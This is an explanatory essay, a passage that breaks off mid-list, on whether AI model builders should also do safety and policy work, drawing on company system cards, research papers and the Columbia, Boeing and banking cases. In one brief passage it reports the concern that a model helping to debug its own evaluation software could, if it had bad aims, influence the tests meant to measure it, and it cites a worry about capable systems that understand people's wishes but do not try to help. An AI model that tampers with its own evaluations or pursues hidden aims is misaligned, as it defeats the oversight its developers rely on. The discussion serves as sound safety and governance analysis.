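# Should AI researchers also build safeguards and policy? Evidence on separating builders from safety workers

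## Builders, safeguard engineers and policy specialists

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually divide the work among people with different jobs. Some train the models and turn them into products. Others test the models for dangerous abilities and build protections against misuse, and others write the rules that the company and its customers have to follow. People in and around the industry disagree about whether this division makes AI safer. Some want the people who build the models to do more of the safety and policy work, while others want to keep the jobs separate so that nobody is the only check on their own work.

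A builder is a researcher or engineer whose main task is to make AI systems more capable or to ship them. A safeguard is a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as a test before release, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a monitor for misuse. A safeguard engineer mainly designs, tests or runs safeguards. A policy specialist writes a company's internal rules or works on laws and standards for AI. These definitions are based on people's main tasks because job titles vary between companies and many people do more than one of these kinds of work.

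*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes a known weakness of dividing responsibility, which it calls the "many hands" problem. Engineers may see themselves as responsible for the quality and safety of one product, and expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to handle the wider effects. The ethicists a company brings in to address those effects may advise "without real say". The paper is a review that offers possible explanations, and it does not measure how often this happens.

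The split between builders and safety workers is easy to confuse with a dispute between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety researchers, in the narrow sense, concentrate on controlling very capable systems and on catastrophic risk. AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms, such as biased decisions, and on who is accountable for them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community, although about half of the authors with two or more papers had published work touching both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score nearly all of a set of 3,555 papers, and 95.4% were classified as not engaging with the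 other field. This is weak evidence of hostility, because only 32 papers set out to discredit the other field and a technical paper often has no reason to mention it. Both communities study harm from AI, and a member of either could work as a safeguard engineer, so the division of jobs inside a company separates both from the people who build the product.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and described the path to release in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*. (A system card is the document that a company publishes with a new model to report how it tested it.)

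Builders start by training the model. Anthropic trained it on public internet text up to May 2025 and on data from other companies, paid contractors, consenting users and its own systems. Post-training then turned the raw model into an assistant. This stage used reinforcement learning, in which ratings from people and other AI models steer what the model learns to do. It aimed to make the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, so the people who run post-training make the product useful and also put in some of its safeguards.

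Safeguard engineers start work before the model is finished. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some had broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without it, which let testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. The company used the highest score any snapshot reached. Three teams (Bio, Cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel) tested for specific dangerous abilities and wrote a report, which a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised.

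The report and the criticism then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. These two decided that Opus 4.6 could be released under the protections Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. The testers could find problems and the critics could point out ones the testers had missed, but the formal power to delay or block a release lay with the officer and the chief executive.

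The decision also required Anthropic to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Low enough benchmark scores would have ruled this out, but the model had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied on impressions of how it handled long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tooling. A release decision can therefore depend partly on the opinions of staff who have used the model, whatever their job.

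Anthropic has since changed the procedure. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months covering the company's public models and some internal ones. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the officer and the chief executive approve it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and when a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

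A company can also check a model before its own employees get it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, before wider internal use as an agent. The review covered the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). Builders are among the first users of any new model, so a check only at public release would miss a period when employees are already using it.

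OpenAI separates advice from authority more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group is made up of internal safety leaders from several parts of the company. The group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

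Safeguard engineers can also change what a model does for the public without retraining it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser blocks. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 still stop some harmless requests, so whoever sets the margin of safety also decides how useful the product will be. The company ran most of the tests itself and considered outside testers' results when deciding whether to launch.

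Policy specialists work both before and after a model's release. Part of their job is to fit company rules to new laws. In December 2025 Anthropic described a compliance framework for California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful systems to be open about their safety practices, and kept its scaling policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a similar framework in May for the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. After release, companies also have to set and enforce rules for customers. OpenAI's platform safety teams do both policy and safeguard work. They write the usage policies, monitor how the models behave in use, act against violations and pass what they learn to the safety teams that work on earlier stages, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

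### Where people sit, whom they report to and what they can decide

A company can organise its safety work in at least four ways. A quick way to tell them apart is to find the lowest-ranking manager that the safety workers and builders share.

| Arrangement | Who does the safety work | Lowest manager in common with the builders |
|---|---|---|
| Builders do it themselves | Builders, alongside their main task | The building team's own manager |
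| Embedded safety work | Safeguard engineers inside the building team | The building team's own manager |
| Separate team under research | Safeguard engineers in a team of their own | The head of research |
| Independent safety function | Safeguard engineers outside the builders' line of management | The chief executive, or nobody below the board |

A separate safety team under the head of research is not independent in the sense used here, even though it has its own manager and plans, because the head of research also manages the builders and settles disputes between the two groups. Large companies mix these arrangements and revise them often. OpenAI and Google have both reorganised safety teams in recent years.

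None of the four arrangements determines what safety staff may decide, because their authority is separate from where they sit and whom they report to. A safeguard engineer embedded in a building team could hold a veto over its releases, and an independent function could have no power beyond writing memos.

Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators shows that where people work can differ from whom they report to. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported for the Associated Press that the company had committed to embedding third-party evaluators to monitor its safety efforts. The evaluators will work among Anthropic's staff but belong to another organisation. Neither fact establishes whether they could delay a release.

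When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the person hired would sit in the Safety Systems organisation and work across research, policy and product teams. They would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions. This work informs release decisions, but under the company's framework, leadership makes them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is close to the reverse case. The officer has real authority to approve development and deployment decisions, but is a member of staff and makes the largest decisions jointly with the chief executive. The policy does not specify who decides if the two disagree. An outsider who knows only that a company has a safety team, or even that the team is independent, knows very little about who can block a decision.

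### What a builder does when AI writes the code

Writing code is a shrinking part of a builder's job at the leading AI companies. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a company securities filing covered by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The filing also reports that in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, but this increase suggests that engineers can no longer read everything that goes out under their names as carefully as they did two years ago.

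AI is also doing more of the research. Huamani reported that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from almost none in February. Leading a task here means completing most of it from a high-level instruction under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company that month.

Builders are still people. In September Anthropic judged that its newest model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, particularly the senior ones. But their work has changed, and much of it is now choosing what to try, instructing AI agents and judging their results. A builder today sets the task and is responsible for the result, but may not have written the code.

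The same change has reached the safeguard engineers. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, to analyse the results and to fix faults under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence the tests meant to measure it, and warned that teams "may accept code changes they don’t fully understand". The company did not think the risk was significant in this case, partly because it did not expect its training methods to produce such aims and partly because it had found no evidence of them. The second reason is weaker than the first, because such evidence would come from tests the model had helped to repair. If one model writes the builders' code and fixes the safeguard engineers' tools, the two teams can have the same blind spot even if they have separate managers.

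### Three levels of reflection

How much a company can safely leave to its builders depends partly on whether they reflect on the purpose and effects of their research. This reflection has three levels, each more demanding than the one before.

The lowest level is noticing effects. Schiff and colleagues give the example of social media algorithms designed to steer people to entertaining videos, which have also produced "filter bubbles" that may feed political polarisation and misinformation. An engineer who sees that such a system does more than entertain has noticed an effect, even if no one acts on it.

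The next is questioning the goal. Suppose a team is asked to make a facial recognition system for the police less racially biased. The team can treat this as a technical problem, choose a measure of bias and reduce it. Schiff and colleagues argue that the task is inseparable from the question of whether the police should use the system at all. A builder who raises that question has moved from considering the work's effects to questioning its purpose.

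The most demanding level is changing the work itself. Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available, because its capabilities had increased so much. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company instead used the model in a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners. That was a company's decision, but a single builder reaches the same level by dropping a project, choosing a less risky method or holding back a result.

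Observing whether builders change their work is not enough to establish whether they have reflected on it. A builder can run a required safety test without thinking about why it exists. Schiff and colleagues observe that engineers who design AI systems may have limited influence in their organisations, so a builder who has come to doubt a project's goal may be unable to change it.

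## Arguments for joining the jobs and for keeping them apart

Many arguments for giving builders more of the safety work start from a comparison with civil engineering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the most popular AI textbook, has pointed out that engineers have no special name for building bridges that stay up. They just call it building bridges. Russell wants AI researchers to think about their work in the same way, so that getting a system to act as people want is part of making it. He has also drawn a parallel with nuclear fusion, where containment is an intrinsic part of the research, according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.)

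*Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview with the scientist who then led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI. Kohli objected to the idea that safety is a tax on the real work, and thought that developers with ambitious goals would need it to reach them at all. He compared safety to a seat belt. Someone driving one kilometre will probably arrive without wearing one, but someone driving around the world is much more likely to finish the trip with the belt on.

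Written out in full, the case for joining the jobs has four premises:

1. A system that does not reliably do what people want is unfinished, so safety is part of building it.
2. Builders know the system better than anyone else does.
3. Early design choices settle much of the later risk.
4. People who work at a distance from the design cannot change it.

The conclusion is that builders should do more of the safety work. Each of the four premises has some merit, but they support slightly different conclusions.

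### What the premises support

Kohli treats safety as part of building because of how machine learning works. A developer gives the machine a partial description of the behaviour they want, usually a set of examples, and training turns this into a system. The developer then has to find out whether the system learned the intended behaviour or only memorised the examples. Kohli mentions image classifiers that are very accurate but label a school bus as an ostrich when someone slightly alters the picture. The builder has to fix this error whether it is a safety problem, as in a classifier steering a car, or an ordinary defect, as in one sorting holiday photos. This is why Kohli says that machine learning and robustness "are not different from each other".

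One argument for joining the jobs is that builders know the system better than anyone else. Schiff and colleagues argue that even technically trained staff may be unable to imagine improvements to a system they did not help create. They may then ban a system that the builders could have modified, or recommend one whose risks they do not understand. But builders' knowledge of a modern AI model is also limited. They know the training data and methods, and have to discover the model's behaviour by testing, as anyone else would. Kohli compares questioning a neural network to reasoning about a bird, because the questioner cannot assume that it thinks as people do. Builders also know less about their own code than they used to, now that AI agents write most of it.

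*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the example of the internet to argue that early design matters. The internet's early protocols did not have security built in, and this still causes problems for users. The paper also cites an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That estimate is from a 1984 report on buying aircraft, so it is a poor guide to the figure for AI. AI companies can add some safeguards very late, such as the filters on Claude Fable 5.1. But the paper also makes the more modest claim that adding safety features near the end costs more than building them in from the start.

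Schiff and colleagues make the fullest argument against distance between the two groups, which they call functional separation. They argue that the people who think about a system's wider effects meet its designers only occasionally and have little ability to understand or modify the design. The designers, in turn, do not hear their colleagues weigh profit against policy and social effects, so they never learn to build those trade-offs into their work. Schiff and colleagues want companies to put ethnographers, policy scholars or philosophers on development teams to assess a system's effects while it is still being developed. Each group would have to learn some of the other's language.

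They propose embedded safety work, in which a philosopher may join the team, but the builders' jobs stay the same. The premises about early design and distance are reasons to involve safety staff sooner and bring them closer, which a company could do without giving builders new duties. Only the premise about builders' knowledge favours having builders do the safety work themselves, and AI-written code has weakened that premise the most.

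### How far the bridge comparison holds

Bridge engineers work to settled design codes, which set the loads a bridge has to carry and the margin it needs above them. Everyone on the project designs for safety, but inspectors from outside the design team still check the result. The comparison is therefore a good argument for making safety part of every builder's job, but not for abolishing separate checks. Russell seems to agree, since he has also argued that AI developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, just as a building must pass inspection before it opens.

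AI has no equivalent of the design code. Russell concedes that getting systems to act as people want is a difficult unsolved problem. Kohli thinks checking a system against a specification is hard but writing the specification is harder, because "you can only verify what you can specify". Even "car" is difficult to specify, since a child's scooter may also have four wheels. There is also no agreement on how reliable a system must be. In many fields, people accept the remaining risk once a system reaches a certain level of reliability, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such level exists for risks to humanity's survival, because nobody gets a second attempt.

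Kohli's comparison with ordinary software is closer. Windows used to crash often, and decades of work on testing and on mathematical proofs about programs made crashes rare. Work on security was less successful. Attackers still find flaws, even though every software engineer tries to write a program that does what it should. An AI model released to the public, unlike most bridges, has thousands of people looking for its weaknesses, so it needs testers who try to break it, however good the builders' intentions are.

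DeepMind also had specialist safety teams, although the bridge comparison might suggest otherwise. Kohli ran one, which worked closely with a sister team for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could in principle solve any kind of problem. Kohli evidently saw no contradiction between running a specialist team and believing that everyone is responsible for safety.

Incentives also differ, and this matters more than any of the above. A collapsed bridge is no use to its owner, but some dangerous AI systems could be very useful to theirs, at least for a while. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this point in reply to Kohli, in an interview excerpted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019). Christiano distinguished between failures that stop a product from making money and failures that could damage the long-term future.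 Companies will fix a system that misunderstands its instructions, because it is a bad product. Christiano worried more about a very capable system that understands what people want but is not trying to help them get it.

Builders who care about making a good product will deal with many safety problems without being told to, but they may neglect the worst ones. Christiano thought people concerned about the long term should be "fussy" about which problems they work on. But he also expected a field with twice as many researchers, half of whom really cared about the long term, to handle problems better. This is a good argument for having builders who care about safety, and it doesn't require abolishing separate safety teams.

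### The case for keeping the jobs apart

A builder who also judges whether a model is safe has a conflict of interest, because the same person gains from the release and helps to decide whether it happens. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to matter. Safety testing involves many small decisions, such as whether to dismiss an odd result as noise or spend another week looking into it. Someone who has put months into a model, and hopes for a promotion when it ships, has a reason to lean the same way every time. The danger is greatest when the tests do not settle the matter. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 filled a gap of this sort, and such answers are easily coloured by what the person answering would like to be true. (Companies have a similar conflict when they help write the rules for their own industry.)

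Safeguard engineers have interests too, since they will get the blame if they miss a hazard, while few people will blame them for the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay. A company that gives them the release decision replaces a bias towards release with a bias towards caution. That is probably an improvement when the possible harms are severe and irreversible, but it may not be when the harm is an occasional rude reply from a chatbot.

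Even a builder with nothing to gain would have trouble judging their own work. Builders who assumed that no user would ever combine two of a model's tools are unlikely to test the combination. Christiano describes the same limit in adversarial training, where developers use an adversary to search for situations in which a system fails and then train the system on them. The adversary will not find every such situation, and a tester who shares the builder's assumptions will find even fewer.

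Other industries deal with this through what Hendrycks and Mazeika call separation of duties, which means that no single agent can control or misuse a system alone. They list it with redundancy and with layered defences, in which one protection can catch what another misses. These are principles for designing safe systems. Applying them to how an AI company is organised is a fairly natural extension, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not measure whether they work there.

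Deadlines are another reason to separate the two jobs. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that pressure to be productive and to beat competitors can lead teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, add that progress on usefulness is easier to see than progress on risk. Users quickly report whether a product has improved, and benchmarks measure the improvement, but preventing a catastrophe produces no such feedback. A builder with one spare day and both kinds of work to do will often choose the work that shows a result that day.

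A separate team protects some time from this pressure if it has its own staff and computing power, but it doesn't remove the pressure. Guest and colleagues argue that competition may make it rational for a whole company to spend too little on reducing large-scale risks. An independent safety team still reports to a chief executive who has to worry about competitors.

They also describe a trap they call the dangerous valley. Making a system somewhat safer can lead its developer to want to release it when the public would still be better off without the release, because the developer keeps much of the profit and may bear only a small part of the damage. An embedded safeguard engineer who fixes the most embarrassing faults could help bring a model to this point. An independent function with authority to stop a release could hold the model back, but only if it applies a stricter standard than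 one based on the company's own interests. Guest and colleagues propose licences, which would let a regulator block the release.

Some safety work also needs specialists. Kohli's team tried to prove what a neural network would do for an infinite number of inputs at once. Their method is to describe the whole set of inputs compactly, much as the walls, floor and ceiling of a room enclose every point in it, and then calculate what the network can do for any input in the set. A builder is unlikely to learn this while doing another job. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon also requires a specialist, in this case a biologist.

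Policy work requires yet another kind of knowledge. Schiff and colleagues imagine an algorithm that advises judges on sentences. Its developers train it on cases from one region, and it may work badly in another. Some judges may trust it too much, and others may care more about second chances than about the predictive accuracy it was designed for. A builder could not learn any of this from the code alone. Schiff and colleagues also criticize social scientists, whose frameworks can be too complex and vague to act on, while the engineer has to choose some measure of justice and put it into the system.

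The need for specialists is a reason to have separate jobs but not separate reporting lines, because a biologist can work in the building team and report to its manager. The arguments from conflicts of interest and deadlines do favour an independent safety function.

### Whether safety work speeds up capabilities

Some researchers object to safety work close to the builders because such work can also make AI systems more powerful. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. In one of their examples, a more truthful model might be more accurate, better calibrated (confident only when it is likely to be right) or more honest. Greater accuracy makes the model more capable in general, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They have a similar worry about training models on human preferences, because users prefer smarter models and the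 training will tend to produce what users prefer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater capability has a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They advise researchers to measure both safety and capability. For example, a researcher who improves a model's ability to detect anomalies, which are inputs or behaviour unlike any seen before, should also check whether the model became better at ordinary tasks, such as classifying images. More accurate image classifiers already tend to detect anomalies better, so an improvement that only follows this trend would have come with general progress anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that anomaly detection can also improve without much gain in accuracy, and they want safety research to make this kind of progress.

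Guest and colleagues call the wider concern the relative progress problem. They want safeguards to advance faster than dangerous capabilities, and describe four ways in which work on alignment could have the opposite effect:

- It makes current models more useful. Customers pay more, the developer can afford a larger next model, and the current one can help to build it.
- It produces insights that help builders. One team working on how much text a model can handle at once credited research into the inner workings of neural networks, and wrote that its own work "would not have been possible" without that inspiration.
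- Researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities get hold of money or computing power meant for safety.
- Warnings about powerful AI make people want to build it. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Guest and colleagues doubt that all of these effects are large. Many people already work on making AI more capable, so an accidental insight from a safety team may add little, and AI now gets so much attention that one more warning hardly matters. But the effect of useful models on AI development looks more serious than it did in 2023, when AI helped with that work only "to some extent". Claude already leads part of Anthropic's model research, and a safeguard that leads staff to trust Claude with more of that research also speeds up the next model.

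Kohli said that improving capabilities generally improves safety as well, and named optimisation, a basic tool throughout machine learning, as a field useful for both. Christiano argued that if every kind of AI work increased by the same amount, everything would happen sooner, so average AI work is "roughly a wash" for the long term. Bensinger disagreed in a comment on the excerpt and would consider faster progress in every kind of AI work harmful. Christiano and Bensinger disagree partly about whether people need the extra time, and how a company organises its staff cannot settle that question.

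Some researchers also defend capability work as necessary for safety, arguing that they cannot study certain long-term problems without more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can leave advancing capabilities to the rest of the field. This advice is reasonable for a university researcher but less helpful to a safeguard engineer at an AI company, who has to make that company's next model safe and cannot pick a different problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that a well-meaning team must race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources used for racing might do more good in safety research.

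Only some of this bears on whether safety staff should work alongside builders, since a safer and more useful product earns money whoever made it safe. But insights and computing power leak more easily when safeguard engineers and builders share a team, budget and manager. Embedded staff may also drift towards alignment work that improves the product, which Guest and colleagues expect companies to do anyway because it pays.

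*Safeguarding the safeguards* suggests, as one remedy, sharing some findings only with people working on safeguards when they would also help to build more dangerous systems. That is very hard to do if those people are the builders, or sit beside them. But builders cannot put a safeguard into a model if nobody tells them how it works. Guest and colleagues admit that secrecy would make research harder to check and build on, and say that it will often be the wrong choice. Hendrycks and Mazeika would keep the two kinds of researcher distinct without making them opponents. They would follow computer security, where specialists concentrate on threats and work closely with the engineers who write the software. This seems the better default for an AI company, with secrecy reserved for the rare finding that would clearly do more for capabilities than for safety.

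### Whether a separate team lets builders feel excused

A builder who knows that another team checks for hazards may stop looking for them, which is part of the "many hands" problem. Managers can make the same mistake. Guest and colleagues warn that some alignment work could give people a false sense of security, so that they skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. A well-known safety team could have that effect on the rest of a company even if its members did their jobs well.

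In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a related objection, that safety research will make AI seem safer than it is and so bring forward its release. They replied that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, so too little safety work was the more urgent problem, though they wanted the field to watch for this effect in future. The leading companies now have large safety teams and publish long documents about their work, so the objection is stronger now.

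Joining the jobs would not necessarily stop builders from treating hazards as someone else's concern. If all thirty people on a building team share responsibility for safety, each can assume that a colleague ran the test. A manager who hears that safety is everyone's job may also see no reason to pay for a specialist. Schiff and colleagues, who want integrated teams, also want "a concrete division of labor" so that everyone knows who is accountable for what. A company could keep a separate team and still require a named builder to sign a list of known hazards before each release, which would make it harder for builders to disclaim responsibility for them.

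### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these arguments pull against each other. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose a new model has a hazard that the company could fix before release. Someone has to notice the hazard, report it, and get the company to act on the report, so the chance of a fix is

chance noticed × chance reported once noticed × chance acted on once reported.

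| Arrangement | Noticed | Reported | Acted on | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded safety work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Separate team that only advises | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Separate team with authority to stop a release | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

Embedded staff notice most hazards because they see the system every day, but they report only half of them because their manager wants to ship. When they do report one, the people who can fix it are in the same room. A separate team notices fewer hazards but reports nearly all of those it finds. If it can only advise, the company ignores most of its reports, and it does worse than the embedded staff. With authority to stop a release, it does better than the embedded staff, although that authority doesn't help it notice more hazards.

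The ranking could easily change. If embedded staff reported 65% of the hazards they noticed instead of 50%, they would get 41.6% of them fixed, slightly more than the team with authority. A company might achieve this without reorganising, through an anonymous reporting line and a manager who does not punish staff for bad news.

Most large companies would want more than one layer. If a company has both embedded staff and an advisory team, the chance of a fix depends on whether they miss the same things. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.68 × 0.82, or about 0.56, so the chance of a fix rises from 0.32 to 0.44. If the advisory team catches nothing that the embedded staff miss, the chance stays at 0.32 despite the expense of a second team. Two teams that rely on the same AI model may be close to the second case.

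The same calculation can include the worry that builders will feel excused from safety work. Suppose that once the advisory team exists, the embedded staff relax and notice only 50% of hazards. They then get only 20% of all hazards fixed. If the two layers fail independently, together they reach 34%, barely more than the embedded staff managed alone. If the advisory team again adds nothing, the total is 20%, and the company is less safe than it was before hiring the team.

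The calculation treats all hazards as equally bad and leaves out false alarms, which could be a serious problem if a team with authority blocks harmless releases. It also counts a stopped release as a fix, even though the builders still have to repair the fault.

Real evidence would have to replace each of the invented numbers. To learn who notices more, researchers could plant faults in a model and ask insiders and outsiders to find them, as some audit experiments do. If both groups search the same model separately, comparing their lists would also show how often they miss the same faults. Reporting is harder to measure because there is no record when someone stays silent, so the best sources are interviews, anonymous surveys and inquiries after accidents. How often a company acts on a report should be easiest to measure, since companies usually record both the recommendation and the decision,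 but the company has to be willing to share those records. This number also matters most in the example, where raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 moves the separate team from the worst of the three arrangements to the best.

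## Evidence from other industries and from controlled experiments

NASA had a separate safety organisation when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Several engineers worried about the strike while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers treated it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

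### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

NASA officials initially told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Board found that this did not reflect reality. Safety staff belonged to both the team that assessed the damage and the team that managed the mission, but they were largely silent in both. Researchers who study organisations call this decoupling, a gap between stated policies and actual practices or outcomes.

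Much of the explanation was that the shuttle programme bought safety services from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programme they were supposed to check. They also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. They could either rubber-stamp the programme's engineering or try to win an argument in committee, where the other side nearly always had more information.

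One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He advised the programme's manager on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters. The Board pointed out that this required him to independently assess his own activities.

Reviewers had been warning NASA about these problems since 1986. After the Challenger accident that year, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority that was independent of the programmes. NASA set up an office that year but didn't give it that authority, and safety work still relied on the programmes for funding. Government auditors objected to the funding arrangement in 1990, and a 1999 review again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. NASA's organisation chart in 2002 showed an independent safety office at headquarters,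 so an outsider would have had to look at the budget to see that safety work depended on the programmes for money.

The Board wanted NASA to create a technical authority that would set engineering standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical standard. Control over waivers mattered because the shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could each destroy the vehicle and its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

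The Board also criticised NASA for separating system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, and found that the safety engineers had too little influence on design. Its model was the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where responsibility for safety lies with the engineers who own the technical requirements, not solely with an oversight office. Senior headquarters staff there also rotate through jobs in the field. The Board's main distinction was therefore between people responsible for cost and schedule and people responsible for technical requirements. An AI company could make the same distinction by giving some of its best engineers control of the safety requirements and no responsibility for launch dates.

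The evidence that independent safety staff reduce failures is suggestive. The Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, reported a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board chose these organisations for their good records and did not look for organisations with independent safety staff and bad records. Military and commercial launches also differ in many other ways. The Board expected people inside NASA to resist its changes and left NASA to work out the detailed design, as NASA's follow-up document *Organizational Structure* records.

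### Boeing engineers who certified Boeing aircraft

For the Boeing 737 MAX, some of the builder's employees did part of the regulator's job. Manufacturers have to show the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets the safety rules. The FAA has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers because it has too few specialists to do it all. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these engineers, who had previously answered more directly to the FAA. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, according to figures a US House of Representatives committee later published.

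New flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down, and it contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing suppressed many safety activities around this software because of business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system already worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about.

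Besides the problems with delegation, the outside check failed because the FAA's own specialists lacked full information about the final, more powerful version of the software. An independent reviewer who relies on the builder for information is in much the same position as NASA's safety staff.

In September 2019, Boeing changed its reporting lines so that engineers would report to the company's chief engineer instead of mainly to business unit managers, and a new safety organisation would review their concerns. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf and banned Boeing from interfering with them. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA in 2024 found that Boeing had restructured how it managed these employees, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, particularly when managers decided on pay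 and furloughs.

There is no clean test of whether the new reporting lines made the aircraft safer. A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, but the cause was missing bolts, a manufacturing fault that is weak evidence about the effect of changing whom design engineers report to. Boeing also changed several things at once, under intense outside scrutiny.

### What AI researchers have taken from past disasters

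Kroll and colleagues want people who work on AI to learn from cases like these, and reject the idea that AI is so new that its developers have to invent safety from scratch. In the disasters they review, which include Challenger, the Bhopal chemical leak and a radiotherapy machine that killed patients in the 1980s, people usually knew about the hazard beforehand but the organisation did not act. They recommend senior roles for safety staff, clear records of who is responsible for what, honest investigation of near misses, and a workplace that tolerates relentlessly critical colleagues.

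They are sceptical of leaving safety to builders. They think many current methods treat safety as a property of the model and end up "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" or to users. One of their examples is a healthcare algorithm that used the past cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. The US health system spends less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias and still missed this. Even builders who reflect on the effects of their work can overlook one that someone with different training would have spotted.

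Disaster studies are limited because they start with organisations that had disasters. Rushed schedules and weak safety offices may be just as common in organisations that never have a serious accident. Finding out requires comparing many organisations, and banking is one of the few industries where researchers have done this.

### Risk officers in banks

A bank's traders can earn large bonuses by taking risks that pay off in most years and occasionally cause enormous losses. Risk managers are supposed to restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether banks with stronger risk management did better in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012). They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and scored each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009 with available data.

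The score combined six facts from company filings. Four were about the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the whole bank:

- whether the bank had one
- whether they were an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
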